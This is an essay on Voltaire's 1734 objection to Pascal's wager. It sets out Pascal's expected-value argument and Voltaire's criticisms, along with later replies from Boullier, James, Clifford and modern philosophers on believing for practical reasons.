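# Voltaire's objection to Pascal's wager

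## What Pascal argued and what Voltaire answered

Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God, named after the French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662). Pascal argued that since we cannot know whether God exists and must live one way or the other, we should bet that God exists, because the possible gain is infinite. In 1734 Voltaire published an answer about a page long, and writers on the wager still quote two sentences of it. In one, he objected that his interest in believing a thing "is not a proof of the existence of that thing". In the other, he called Pascal's passage "a bit indecent and childish" because the idea of gambling did not suit so grave a subject (quoted in English in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*).

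The wager comes from Pascal's *Pensées* ("Thoughts"), his notes for a defence of Christianity that he did not live to finish. His friends published the notes in 1670. The wager takes up one note, headed "Infinite, nothing", which fills both sides of two sheets with writing that runs in all directions and is full of corrections. Scholars still disagree about parts of it. Pascal first became interested in the mathematics of chance through gambling problems, and the note refers throughout to coins, cards and stakes. A few earlier authors had made similar arguments, but Pascal turned the idea into a calculation.

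Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes had tried to prove that God exists by offering evidential reasons, which bear on whether a claim is true. Pascal offered a prudential reason, which bears on whether believing or doing something benefits a person.

### The wager

Pascal argues that if God exists, he has neither parts nor limits and so has nothing in common with us. We therefore cannot work out what he is, or even whether he exists. Faith may tell a Christian that God exists, but Pascal sets faith aside here and speaks "according to natural lights". Because "reason can decide nothing here", he compares the question to a coin toss at the far end of an infinite distance, in which the reader must choose heads or tails.

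Pascal then has an opponent object that those who call heads and those who call tails are equally at fault, and that the right course is not to bet at all. Pascal replies, "Yes; but you must wager. It is not optional. You are embarked." This makes the wager a forced choice, in which declining to choose has the same result as taking one of the options. Betting on God, in Pascal's sense, means taking up a religious life and keeping to it until death. Someone who never decides has not taken up that life, and so gets the same result as someone who decided against it.

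Pascal says the bettor risks two things, reason and happiness. Neither choice harms reason more than the other, since reason cannot settle the matter. For happiness, he first tries a quick answer: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." If that were right, the argument would need no mathematics, because betting on God could never turn out worse than betting against. But a religious life requires sacrifices, and Pascal's imagined opponent replies, "I may perhaps wager too much."

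Pascal answers with a coin toss, which is easier to follow with two modern terms. A person's credence in a claim is how probable they take it to be, from 0 to 1. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a player stakes one life on a fair coin, so their credence in winning is ½. The prize includes the stake, so a prize of two lives is a net gain of one, and a prize of three is a net gain of two.

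- Prize of two lives: (½ × 1) − (½ × 1) = 0
- Prize of three lives: (½ × 2) − (½ × 1) = ½

If the prize is two lives, the player breaks even on average and may play or not. If it is three, the player gains half a life on average, and Pascal thinks that anyone who has to play would be imprudent not to stake a life. Amis de Port-Royal's *Dieu à pile ou face*, a presentation on the note, does the same sums and adds a worse game, in which the prize is only one and a half lives and the player loses a quarter of a life on average.

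The same calculation works for any odds. If the stake is *m*, the prize *M* and the credence in winning *p*, the expected value is *p*(*M* − *m*) − (1 − *p*)*m* = *pM* − *m*. The bet is favourable whenever the prize is larger than *m* divided by *p*. A player who stakes one life at a credence of one in ten needs a prize of more than ten lives, and at one in a million, more than a million lives. So if the prize is finite, a sceptic can always make the bet unfavourable by lowering the credence far enough.

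Pascal rules out that way out by making the prize infinite. The reader stands to win "an infinity of an infinitely happy life", while "what you stake is finite". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the choice in its now usual form, where *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ can be any finite values.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Bet against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

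Let *p* be the reader's credence that God exists. The expected values are then:

- Bet on God: (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁) = ∞
- Bet against God: (*p* × *f*₂) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₃) = some finite number

Any positive fraction of an infinite amount is still infinite, and adding or subtracting a finite amount makes no difference to it. So the result is the same at a credence of one half and at one in a billion, and it doesn't depend on Pascal's "equal risk" of gain and loss, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". The unbeliever can't change the result by making *f*₁ very bad, say a whole life wasted on fasting and prayer, because a wasted life is a finite loss. Some readers take the "misery" Pascal mentions to be damnation and replace *f*₂ with minus infinity, which only makes betting against God look worse.

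The calculation requires a credence in God above zero. Infinity times zero is conventionally zero, so for someone certain that there is no God, the prize drops out and only *f*₁ and *f*₃ remain to compare. The credence also cannot be infinitely small, and Pascal provides for this when he speaks of one chance of gain against "a finite number of chances of loss". Finally, the calculation assumes that a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected value.

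Pascal considers one objection to the arithmetic, that the gap between a certain stake and an uncertain prize is so great that it cancels the infinite prize. He replies that every gambler risks something certain for something uncertain, and that doing so is not unreasonable. The uncertainty of a win counts in proportion to the chances of winning and losing, and multiplying by *p* expresses this.

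The opponent now gives in, but asks whether there is any way of seeing the faces of the cards. Pascal answers that there is, through "Scripture and the rest". The opponent still complains, "I am so made that I cannot believe." Pascal advises him to stop looking for more proofs and to work on his passions, which Pascal takes to be the real obstacle. He should do what others in his position have done, which is to take holy water, have masses said, and act as if he believed. Belief will follow naturally. Pascal adds that this *vous abêtira*, which literally means that it will make you a beast, though the English translation softens it to "deaden your acuteness". Pascal then takes back the idea that the unbeliever had much to lose. The new believer will be honest, humble, grateful and a sincere friend, will miss only the "poisonous pleasures" of glory and luxury, and will be better off in this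 life too.

According to the editors of the Port-Royal edition, whose summary Amis de Port-Royal quotes, Pascal wished only to show unbelievers, on their own principles, that believing was to their advantage and that they ought to choose belief if the choice depended on their will.

### Voltaire's fifth remark

Voltaire lived in England from 1726 to 1728 and based a book of letters on the visit, covering English religion, government, science and literature. The English edition of 1733 does not discuss Pascal. In June of that year, Voltaire asked his friend Formont whether he should add a few reflections on Pascal's *Pensées*, since he had long wanted to fight "this giant". Calisti, in *Tre critiche settecentesche all’«Anti-Pascal» di Voltaire*, counts five French editions from 1734, four of which contain a 25th letter made up of 57 remarks on Pascal. Each remark quotes a passage from Pascal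 and answers it. The fifth remark deals with the wager.

Voltaire's extract starts with the sentence "Not to bet that God exists is to bet that he does not." Pascal's manuscript has no such sentence, only an exchange in which the opponent wants to abstain and is told he must wager. Voltaire was quoting the text of the *Pensées* that his contemporaries knew, which differed a good deal from modern editions. His extract stops at the bet of one life to win two, where the player breaks even, and leaves out the prize of three lives and the infinite prize.

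Voltaire calls that opening sentence plainly false. He writes that a person who doubts and asks for enlightenment surely bets neither for nor against God's existence. He therefore denies that the choice is forced, because a person can inquire without betting.

Voltaire then briefly objects to Pascal's tone. He finds the passage a little indecent and childish, and says the idea of a game, of losing and winning, does not suit the seriousness of the subject.

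Voltaire also asks for proof. If someone promised him the empire of the world for believing that this person was right, he would wish with all his heart that the person was right, but he would reply, "until you have proved it to me, I cannot believe you". First, a reward for believing something has no bearing on whether it is true, so Pascal has given a prudential reason where Voltaire wants an evidential one. Second, even a man who badly wants the reward cannot make himself believe at will. Voltaire therefore says that Pascal should begin "by convincing my reason".

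Voltaire's next objection is aimed at Pascal's own God, while the earlier ones would apply to a wager on almost any god. Pascal belonged to the Jansenists, a strict movement within French Catholicism named after the theologian Cornelius Jansen. They held that God has chosen a few people to save, the elect, and that nobody can earn a place among them by effort. Voltaire grants that he has an interest in there being a God. But he asks what interest he has in believing Pascal if, in Pascal's system, God came for so few, the small number of the elect is so frightening, and "I can do nothing at all by myself". He says he has a clear interest in being persuaded of the contrary. He also asks how Pascal dares to show him an infinite happiness to which hardly one man in a million has the right to aspire. If Voltaire is right about Pascal's system, the infinite value in the top row of the table goes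 only to those God chose beforehand, rather than to everyone who bets on God.

Voltaire ends by telling Pascal to argue differently. He objects that Pascal talks of bets and heads or tails at one moment, and at the next frightens the reader with the thorns he scatters on a path that Voltaire says he wants to and must follow. Voltaire says such reasoning would make nothing but atheists if the voice of all nature did not cry out that there is a God, with a force equal to the weakness of "these subtleties".

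Voltaire was a deist, someone who accepts a creator on the evidence of nature and reason without relying on revelation. He agreed with Pascal that God exists but disagreed about what God and human beings are like. In the preface to his remarks on Pascal, he defends humanity against a "sublime misanthrope" who paints all men as wicked and wretched. He thought people were less wicked and less unhappy than this, and were in their right place in nature. Trousson (2007), in *Voltaire entre Zaïre et les Lettres philosophiques*, points out that Voltaire found predestination monstrous, and cites a later treatise in which he put the saved at one soul in five or six million. Calisti finds this hostility as early as 1722, in the poem *Épître à Uranie*, where Voltaire cries out against a tyrant God who comes to save only a few and appeals instead to a God common to all.

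Voltaire publicly presented his attack on Pascal as a service to religion. He wrote in the preface that proving Christianity was not the job of metaphysics, and that writers who had recently published books defending it were propping up an oak with reeds. He told Formont in private that he would choose his passages to tear Pascal's skin without making Christianity bleed.

The authorities ordered Voltaire's arrest in May 1734, and on 10 June the Parlement of Paris, the city's high court, had the book torn up and burned at the foot of the great staircase of the Palais de justice. The printer, Jore, spent two weeks in the Bastille and later lost his licence. Voltaire was away at a friend's wedding, got word in time and took refuge at Cirey, in Champagne. As Trousson recounts, he could hardly reissue a condemned book under its own title, so he split it up and scattered the pieces through his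 later collections. Editors reassembled it only in the early twentieth century.

This history probably explains some of the confusion over how to cite the remark, which is the fifth in the 25th letter and appeared in 1734. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places it in the "17th letter" and dates it to 1778, but the 17th letter is one of those on philosophy and science, and 1778 is when Voltaire published a second set of remarks on Pascal. A standard nineteenth-century edition of his collected works files the 1734 remarks under 1728, based on the date Voltaire gave for a friend's letter quoted in the sixth remark, though one of the edition's editors argued that Voltaire had misremembered the year. The literary historian Antony McKenna, whom Calisti follows, thinks Voltaire began writing the remarks in 1732.

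## Whether an interest in believing counts for anything

Voltaire makes two claims with his example of being promised the empire of the world for believing something. The first is that a reward for believing something is no evidence that it is true, and the second is that nobody can believe something for the sake of a reward. These claims need separate answers.

### A reward is not evidence

Smoke over a roof is an evidential reason to think a house is on fire, while a £100 reward for thinking so is only a prudential reason.

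Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that her key opens a certain chest, and trying it costs her £1.

| What the chest holds | Her credence that the key fits | Expected value of trying it |
|---|---|---|
| A penny | 1/10 | (1/10 × £0.01) − £1 = −£0.999 |
| £1 billion | 1/10 | (1/10 × £1,000,000,000) − £1 = £99,999,999 |

What is in the chest has no bearing on whether the key fits, so her credence is the same in both rows. It has a great deal of bearing on whether she should try the key. With a billion pounds inside she should certainly try, and she should still expect to fail nine times in ten. If she came to expect success because the money was so attractive, she would be making the mistake Voltaire describes. (A promise can also become harder to believe as it grows, which matters for Pascal's mugging, but that pushes credence down.)

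Pascal does not make this mistake. Thirouin (1994) points out in *Propositions sur le « Pari » de Pascal* that Pascal brings in the wager only after giving up on proving that God exists, and that he doesn't try to work out how probable it is either. Thirouin calls the wager a rule of action, which does nothing, even indirectly, to advance knowledge. In the example, Pascal would be telling the woman to try the key.

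Pascal's first editors had made the same point in their note of 1670, where they claim only that belief is to the unbeliever's advantage. Voltaire very probably knew this note, because he was using their text, and Thirouin says they added the sentence he attacks first.

Voltaire's first claim is true, but Pascal never denied it. It would refute someone who argued that God must exist because we would be much better off if he did.

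Voltaire's objection does show that the wager works only for a reader who already has some credence in God, which the size of the prize can't provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes atheists who put their credence at exactly zero, for instance because they think the idea of an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being contradicts itself. Only an argument about whether God exists could move them. A reader might also have no credence at all, not even zero. If, as Pascal says, reason "can decide nothing here", then anyone who names a number, even one half, is pretending to have evidence they lack. The philosopher Thomas Morris called this condition "epistemic nullity". It is awkward for Pascal because his calculation needs a number and his own words suggest that there isn't one.

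### Whether anyone can believe for a reward

Voltaire's second claim also appears in Pascal's note, where the opponent complains that he cannot believe. The editors of 1670 evidently agreed that belief doesn't depend on the will, at least not directly, since they wrote only about what unbelievers ought to choose if it did.

Thirouin stresses the moment when the opponent admits that he cannot answer the argument but still doesn't believe. Pascal could have accused him of inconsistency, but instead accepts without protest that his whole demonstration has failed to persuade. On Thirouin's reading, anything practical the unbeliever learns from the argument must come from this failure, which should make him realise that he had already made a choice, and that it was unreasonable.

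Pascal then prescribes holy water, masses and quieter passions. He expected this to work because of what he called "the machine". Amis de Port-Royal compares the word with a 1646 letter in which Descartes likened animals to clocks, saying that swallows come in spring as a clock strikes the hour, without thought. Pascal held that human beings are partly like this too, and that habit can train the machine where proofs cannot. This is probably why he was willing to write *vous abêtira*, since the regimen works on the part of us we share with the beasts.

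Two made-up offers show how far this answers Voltaire. In the first, a rich eccentric will pay a million pounds to anyone who believes, at noon today, that the number of trees in France is even. A woman who wants the money can say that the number is even, or bet on it, but she will not believe it at noon. Voltaire is right about offers like this one. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that the difficulty comes from what belief is, not from an accident of human psychology. To believe something is to take it to be true, and she could hardly do that while knowing that she had picked the belief for the money.

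In the second offer, the eccentric will pay her the million if she moves to a village of keen astrologers and comes to share their outlook. She is to cast horoscopes every morning, read the villagers' books and stop seeing her sceptical friends. She can start tomorrow, because every step is an ordinary action. After five years she may well believe in astrology. The money gives her a reason to take these steps, even though she couldn't have believed on the day she signed up.

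Voltaire's promise of an empire is an offer of the first kind, while Pascal's wager is of the second, because Pascal asks people to keep up a way of life until death. Voltaire's second claim therefore does not apply to most of what Pascal proposed, though it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the calculation alone should make a person believe.

The regimen may fail. If the reader's credence in God is 1 in 10 and the chance that the regimen will bring faith is 1 in 2, the chance of winning drops to 1 in 20. That could turn a good bet into a bad one if the prize were finite, but it makes no difference when the prize is infinite, because a twentieth of infinity is still infinite.

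But this convenience creates a problem for Pascal. Someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger also has some chance, perhaps 1 in 1,000, of ending up a believer anyway. Multiplied by infinity, that chance gives the hamburger the same expected value as a lifetime of masses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to Antony Duff and Alan Hájek. To escape it, Pascal's defenders have to add something to his argument. George Schlesinger proposed that where several options have infinite expected value, we should choose the one most likely to win the prize. This rule seems sensible and would favour the masses, but it doesn't follow from Pascal's arithmetic. Hájek has offered versions of the wager that change the value of salvation so that a lower chance of it is worth less.

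A follower of Pascal could also say that God rewards a sincere attempt to believe, even if it fails. But this assumes that we know what God rewards, and Pascal began by saying that we can't know what God is.

### Whether such a belief would be wrong

The astrology example raises a different worry, which is that these methods produce belief whether or not the belief is true. Five years in the village would make someone believe in astrology even if astrology were false, and Pascal's regimen would likewise make someone believe in God even if God did not exist. Pascal even tells the unbeliever to stop looking for more proofs.

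The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford made the classic case against beliefs acquired like this in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He imagines a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner is unsure whether the ship is sound, but an inspection would be expensive, so he reminds himself how many voyages it has survived, trusts in Providence and talks himself out of his doubts. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because either way he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had.

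Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. This is a strict form of evidentialism, the view that only evidence can justify a belief. He didn't make an exception for private beliefs that seem to hurt nobody, because people pick up their habits of thought from one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, someone who believes on insufficient evidence harms society by promoting credulity.

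Pascal's convert resembles the shipowner in getting rid of his doubts by working on himself. The large difference is that the shipowner could have had the ship inspected, whereas Pascal claims that no investigation would settle whether God exists. Clifford would answer that we should then suspend judgement. Whether Pascal's reader can do that depends on whether the choice is really forced.

Clifford's appeal to harm is weaker against Pascal than it looks. Credulity may do great damage, but only finite damage, and in Pascal's calculation an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. To block the wager, Clifford needs a duty that no reward can outweigh. One candidate is a duty not to corrupt one's own mind, which a regimen that is supposed to make a person a beast seems to violate. Another comes from the philosopher Terence Penelhum, who thought it immoral of God to deny honest unbelievers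 eternal happiness and believed that anyone who adopts the belief for the reward becomes complicit. Philip Quinn replied that if God treats unbelievers justly, he does no wrong by giving believers more than they deserve. This reply works only if God does treat unbelievers justly, which Pascal's argument leaves open.

Other philosophers object on non-moral grounds that a reward is the "wrong kind of reason" for a belief. If a demon will torture you unless you admire him, you have an excellent reason to try to admire him, but the threat doesn't make him any more admirable. Pamela Hieronymi, in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), explains such cases by asking which question a reason bears on. Someone who believes that the ship is safe has settled the question of whether it is safe. A reward for believing this bears on a different question, whether it would be good to have the belief. The reward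 can therefore be a reason to bring the belief about, but the belief itself cannot rest on it.

This is close to what Voltaire meant, but more exact. It does not refute Pascal's advice to go to mass, because going to mass is an action and a reward is an ordinary reason to act.

Susanna Rinard goes further in Pascal's direction, arguing in *No Exception for Belief* (2017) that we should judge beliefs as we judge everything else. If it is rational to wear a raincoat when doing so has the highest expected value, it is rational to believe something when believing it has the highest expected value. Voltaire's "I cannot believe you" is an obvious objection, and she takes up a version of it in *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019). She is willing to grant that nobody can believe without evidence, but evidence may help produce a belief without being the person's reason for holding it. A man needs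 a pavement to walk to the baker's, but his reason for going is the bread. Similarly, a convert might need some evidence to believe at all and still believe for the sake of the reward.

Rinard's reply shows that Voltaire moved too quickly from "I need proof" to "only proof can be my reason". It is less convincing about how the convert could explain his own belief. If someone asks him why he thinks God exists and he answers "because I shall be rewarded", he sounds as if he doesn't yet think so. Hieronymi can explain why that answer sounds wrong, while Rinard has to argue that it is acceptable despite how it sounds. Their disagreement makes little difference to the wager itself, because both would accept the prize as a reason to take up the regimen. It matters more once the regimen has produced a believer, who on Hieronymi's view will need to see something as evidence. Pascal seems to have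 expected this, since he points his opponent to "Scripture and the rest".

One could also distinguish practical rationality, which seeks the best result, from theoretical rationality, which fits belief to evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it isn't obvious that practical rationality should win when the two conflict, and adds that Pascal himself admits his follower may have to "renounce reason". The last point seems to be a misreading. In the French that Thirouin quotes, the player who must renounce reason is the one who refuses the bet, keeping his life "plutôt que de la hasarder pour le gain infini" (rather than risk it for the infinite gain).

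### Boullier's defence and Voltaire's reply

In *Tre critiche settecentesche all’«Anti-Pascal» di Voltaire*, Calisti describes two answers to Voltaire from 1735, by Jean-Baptiste Molinier and Pierre-François Le Coq de Villeray, who mostly dismissed him as a shallow poet. David Renaud Boullier, a Calvinist pastor born in Utrecht to a French refugee family, also looked down on Voltaire as a poet, but he answered the remark on the wager by insisting that the proof Voltaire asked for already existed. His *Défense de Pascal*, published in 1741 as part of a longer work on religion, went through ten editions. He wrote that he had at first thought an answer unnecessary, because Voltaire attacking Pascal was like a butterfly attacking Jupiter's eagle. He answered all 57 remarks in order and agreed with only the last, which is about poetry.

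Calisti, in *Sentieri verso la modernità*, quotes Boullier's article on the wager at length. Boullier begins from Voltaire's own closing claim that all nature cries out that there is a God. If that is so, Boullier argues, a man who stops his ears is denying an obvious truth rather than doubting neutrally, and he has made the most reckless bet of all. Calisti thinks this argument fails against Voltaire, and he is probably right. Voltaire already accepted the God of nature and had no need to bet on him, but he thought a person could reasonably doubt Pascal's God.

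Boullier next tells Voltaire to believe as much or as little as he likes of Pascal's "particular system" about the small number of the elect. The proofs of God and religion don't depend on that system, he says, and Voltaire should accept them, since he has so much interest in doing so. Interest plays a smaller role here than in the wager. It gives Voltaire a motive for not turning away from the proofs, but the proofs are supposed to convince him, so Boullier in effect concedes that interest proves nothing.

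He does add one argument closer to Pascal's. If religion is true, an unbeliever is certain to be damned, because God's elect are all believers. Someone who gives up unbelief still can't know whether he is one of the elect, but he has at least some presumption in his favour.

Voltaire read Boullier's book and took account of at least three of its criticisms in later editions of the *Lettres philosophiques*, including one in the remark on the wager. Answering Boullier openly was harder, because French authors thought it beneath them to reply to critics. Voltaire instead replied in a "private" letter to the Dutch mathematician Willem Jacob 's Gravesande, which he published in Amsterdam in 1743 in the same volume as his play *Mahomet*.

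Voltaire almost certainly never sent the letter. 's Gravesande died in February 1742, and the letter first appears in the manuscript that Voltaire supplied for the edition that November. The manuscript is dated Brussels, August 1741, yet in it Voltaire describes experiments under way in a darkened room that he had built at Cirey and had long since stopped using. He also jokes about an instrument that 's Gravesande did not describe in print until 1742.

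The letter mocks Boullier more than it answers him, and it keeps to two subjects, original sin and the limits of knowledge. Voltaire says that faith may require us to believe in original sin but reason can't discover it, and he compares those who insist on human misery to a quack who tells a healthy man he is ill in order to sell him pills. On the limits of knowledge, he praises the English philosopher John Locke for keeping inquiry within bounds. He does not defend his remark on the wager. The nearest he comes is a joke about a learned man who offers to prove to him that he is immortal. Voltaire replies that he would be delighted, since he wants to be immortal as much as the man does, and that he wrote his epic poem, the *Henriade*, for no other purpose.

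## Whether the bet is unseemly, avoidable or open to everyone

### Whether a calculating faith is a bad one

The abbé de Villars found the wager undignified before Voltaire did. In 1671, a year after the *Pensées* appeared, he complained that Pascal rested the most important truth in the world on an idea "so base and so puerile" as a game of heads or tails. In *Two caricatures, I*, the philosopher James Franklin (1998) quotes both men, and thinks that indignation has kept critics from seeing what the argument is.

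As a complaint about tone, the objection doesn't weaken Pascal's argument. Suppose a surgeon tells two parents that operating on their daughter is like rolling a die, and that a six would kill her. He has chosen his words badly, but the risk is still one in six and the parents still have to decide. Franklin adds that people tend to think less carefully about a subject the more it matters, so they calculate carefully about their investments but guess at the meaning of life.

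The American philosopher William James turned the same distaste into a better objection. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), he wrote that faith must be down to its last resources when it expresses itself in "the language of the gaming-table". He thought a faith in masses and holy water adopted after such a calculation would "lack the inner soul of faith's reality". He added that if we were in God's place, we would probably enjoy refusing such believers their infinite reward.

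This objection concerns the prize as well as good taste. In the original table, betting on God has infinite value if God exists. If God turns away everyone who came to him by calculating, the bettor gets only a finite value and the argument fails. But the reader would have to be certain of this to reject the argument on these grounds. If the reader's credence in God is 1 in 10, and God accepts one calculating believer in 100, the chance of winning is still 1 in 1,000, which is enough when the prize is infinite.

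Alternatively, the reader might think that God is kinder to honest unbelievers. If God accepts one in 50 of them, staying an honest unbeliever gives a 1 in 500 chance of the prize. Both options then have infinite expected value, and Schlesinger's rule of choosing the option more likely to win favours not betting. Pascal can't easily exclude this if God is as unknowable as Pascal says.

Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* (2018), replies that a person's motives for accepting a conclusion don't affect whether the argument for it is valid. He is right, and this answers Voltaire's complaint but not James's, because James disputes a premise about whom God will reward.

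George Schlesinger answered the charge of greed more directly in *A Central Theistic Argument* (1994). He argued that the happiness at stake is of the most exalted kind, and that wanting it, if this is greed at all, is a "noble greed" that deserves praise. A God worth worshipping would have little reason to punish people for wanting to be with him.

This is more convincing about a saint than about the reader Pascal had in mind. The note offers that reader extra lives, as if they were gambling chips, and may leave him hoping for more of what he already enjoys. But Pascal chose those terms because they were the reader's own. Franklin sees an element of *reductio ad absurdum* here: Pascal starts from the self-interest of worldly people and shows that it gives them no excuse for ignoring religion. James himself concedes that Pascal's own belief had quite different sources, and that he wrote this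 page to persuade others.

The motive that gets someone started also doesn't have to last. A man may join a choir to meet women and stay for the music. Thirouin reads the note this way. He thinks it uses a model of betting that Pascal means to discard, since a reader who comes to believe will conclude that he never risked anything. James's objection would then apply only to converts whose motives never changed. Even so, modern defenders of the wager seem uneasy about it. Wetzel (2008) observes in *Infinite Return* that very few of them have more than an academic interest in its power to persuade, and attributes this partly to good manners.

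### Whether a doubter can decline to bet

Voltaire said that a person who doubts and asks for enlightenment bets neither for nor against God. Franklin replies to critics like Voltaire that Pascal had already said "you must play", and that the wager recommends an action rather than an opinion.

Voltaire and Franklin are each right about a different question, and James's examples of forced and unforced choices help to separate the two. Choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one isn't forced, because you can stay at home. "Either call my theory true or call it false" isn't forced either, because you can say nothing. But "Either accept this truth or go without it" is forced. A person can decline to say whether God exists but can't avoid the choice of whether to live a religious life, because anyone who hasn't taken it up is living without it. James compares the sceptic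 to a man who keeps putting off a proposal until he is sure that the woman will turn out to be an angel, and so loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

Thirouin finds a similar idea in Pascal's mathematics. Pascal had worked out how gamblers should divide the stakes if they break off a game early, and he called the fair division a *parti*. On Thirouin's reading, the unbeliever in Pascal's note has been in the game since birth and can only play on or quit. Refusing to bet on God means quitting early with his earthly life as his share. This would explain why Pascal never wrote the sentence Voltaire attacked, that not betting on God is betting against him.

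But a choice can be forced without being urgent. A third row in the table shows what difference this makes.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Bet against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |
| Keep inquiring | depends on how the inquiry ends | *f*₄ |

Pascal is right that abstaining amounts to betting against God only if the inquirer never makes up her mind and God gives nothing to people who die undecided. Both conditions are doubtful. If they hold, the payoffs for abstaining (the third row) are finite, like those for betting against God (the second).

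She may well make up her mind. Say she gives herself a year to read and think, with a 1 in 500 chance of dying before it ends and, if she lives, a 1 in 2 chance of taking up a religious life. Her chance of taking up that life is then 499 in 1,000, so inquiring also has infinite expected value. Pascal could add Schlesinger's rule to argue that she should bet today, since that gives her a better chance still, but under that rule she would be wrong to spend even an afternoon reading first. Pascal was less strict elsewhere in the *Pensées*, where he calls people who seek God without having found him unhappy but reasonable, and calls only those who live without seeking him "mad".

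God may also reward honest people who die undecided. Catholics in Pascal's Paris disagreed about a similar question. Franklin points out in his later paper that Jesuits such as Antoine Sirmond, who had published his own wager in the 1630s, thought good works done with a good intention might be enough for salvation. On that view, a decent inquirer could win the infinite prize without betting. Pascal's table leaves out this possibility, and Franklin thinks that is why Pascal had to spend time ridiculing the Jesuits.

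The editors of the Kehl edition of Voltaire's works, published in the 1780s, noticed the same gap. In a note reprinted in a later edition of his *Œuvres complètes*, they say it would be quite reasonable to urge people to live morally in case there is a God who punishes crime. But this advice assumes that people can escape punishment without believing, so the editors conclude that nobody whose religion requires faith can use Pascal's argument.

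Franklin advises modern readers, who take more options seriously than Pascal's Parisian did, to investigate religion. He compares them to an animal looking for food. When it knows little about any direction and looking around takes little effort, it does better to look before committing to one. He also quotes Pascal's remark that an heir who finds the deeds to his house would hardly refuse to examine them just because they might be false.

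This brings Franklin close to Voltaire's doubter, except that the size of the prize gives Franklin's inquirer a reason to keep inquiring rather than let the matter drop. Voltaire is right that an honest inquirer has not yet bet against God, but someone who says "nobody knows" and thinks no more about it has, as Pascal claims.

James called a choice "genuine" if it is forced, momentous and living, meaning that both options seem like real possibilities to the person. He drew the bolder conclusion that when evidence by its nature cannot settle a genuine choice, our "passional nature", meaning our hopes, fears and wishes, may and must decide it. In his view, someone who leaves the question open is also obeying a passion, the fear of being wrong, and runs the same risk of missing the truth. James compared Clifford, who demanded sufficient evidence for every belief, to a general who tells his soldiers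 to stay out of battle for ever rather than risk a wound.

James thought that religion, if true, makes believers better off already in this life, and so that an inquirer loses something every day she waits. This answers Voltaire's doubter better than Pascal does, since Pascal's reward comes only after death. But James's argument covers fewer people. It gives a right to believe only to those for whom the option is living, and he says that masses and holy water were not a living option for his Protestant audience, whereas Pascal's arithmetic applies to anyone with a credence above zero. James's argument would not have moved Voltaire, who had no wish to believe in Pascal's God.

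### Whether the prize is open to everyone

Jansenism's strictness about who can be saved helps Pascal against the inquirer, but it also exposes him to Voltaire's most damaging objection, that hardly one man in a million may hope for salvation.

The figure does no damage by itself. Take a reader whose credence in Pascal's God is 1 in 10, and who thinks that this God saves one in a million of those who bet on him and nobody else. Her chance of winning is 1 in 10 million. A finite prize would have to be worth more than ten million times her stake, but with an infinite prize the expected value is still infinite:

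(1/10 × 1/1,000,000 × ∞) + a finite amount = ∞

Betting has raised her chance from zero to something, and Pascal needs no more than that.

An anonymous French manuscript of the same period put more emphasis on the odds. McKenna (2013), in *Réflexions sur l'argument de M. Pascal et de M. Locke*, an edition of the text, dates its first trace to late February 1737, when a police commissioner reported that he had never read anything more obscure. McKenna thinks it very plausible that the author was Fontenelle, a philosopher and populariser of science. In the manuscript, a missionary presents John Locke's version of the wager to a Chinese philosopher. The philosopher agrees that it would be mad to refuse a free ticket in a lottery with a hundred million losing tickets and one winning ticket worth the empire of China. But becoming a Christian would mean giving up a life he is content with, so he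 has to weigh the odds as well as the prize.

He imagines a man who stakes one piastre, a silver coin, against the whole empire. The man wins if a child sets out the 24 letters of the alphabet in order at the first try. The philosopher's sums put the empire at 100 billion piastres and the possible arrangements at about 1.3 × 10³³, which makes this a terrible bet. (He seems to have let letters repeat. With one piece of type for each letter there are about 6.2 × 10²³ arrangements, and the bet is still terrible.)

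This is a good reply to a wager with a finite prize, but it doesn't work against an infinite one. The philosopher avoids the infinite wager only by putting his credence in an afterlife at zero. He adds that he is as certain that there is no life to come as he is of geometry, because Christian doctrine contradicts itself.

McKenna suggests that the tiny chance that the Christian God exists, combined with the tiny chance of being among the elect, makes an infinitely small chance that cancels the infinite prize. But multiplying two small numbers gives a smaller number, not an infinitely small one. The text itself uses the elect to show that a believer can never be sure enough of heaven to be at peace. It does so in a note in the printed edition of 1743, which cites the saying that many are called but few are chosen, and Saint Paul's fear that God might reject even him. This uncertainty lowers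 the value of a religious life on earth but does not reduce the infinite prize.

Voltaire's words "I can do nothing at all by myself" pose a much more serious problem for the wager. If God chose the elect without regard to anything they would do, betting doesn't raise anyone's chance of salvation from zero to one in a million, because the chance is one in a million whether or not they bet.

| | God exists and has chosen the reader | God exists and has not chosen the reader | God does not exist |
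|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | *g*₁ | *f*₁ |
| Bet against God | ∞ | *g*₂ | *f*₃ |

Here *g*₁ and *g*₂ are finite. Both rows have infinite expected value and the same chance of the prize, so the prize gives no reason to prefer either. The choice then depends only on finite considerations, such as whether a life of attending Mass is more agreeable than a worldly one.

J. L. Mackie raised the same possibility in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, there may be an infinite reward for the chosen, "whatever they do", and a finite one for everybody else. The decision table for the chosen then has ∞ in both rows, and the table for everybody else has it in neither. Nobody knows which table applies to them, but in both cases betting has no effect on whether they receive the infinite reward.

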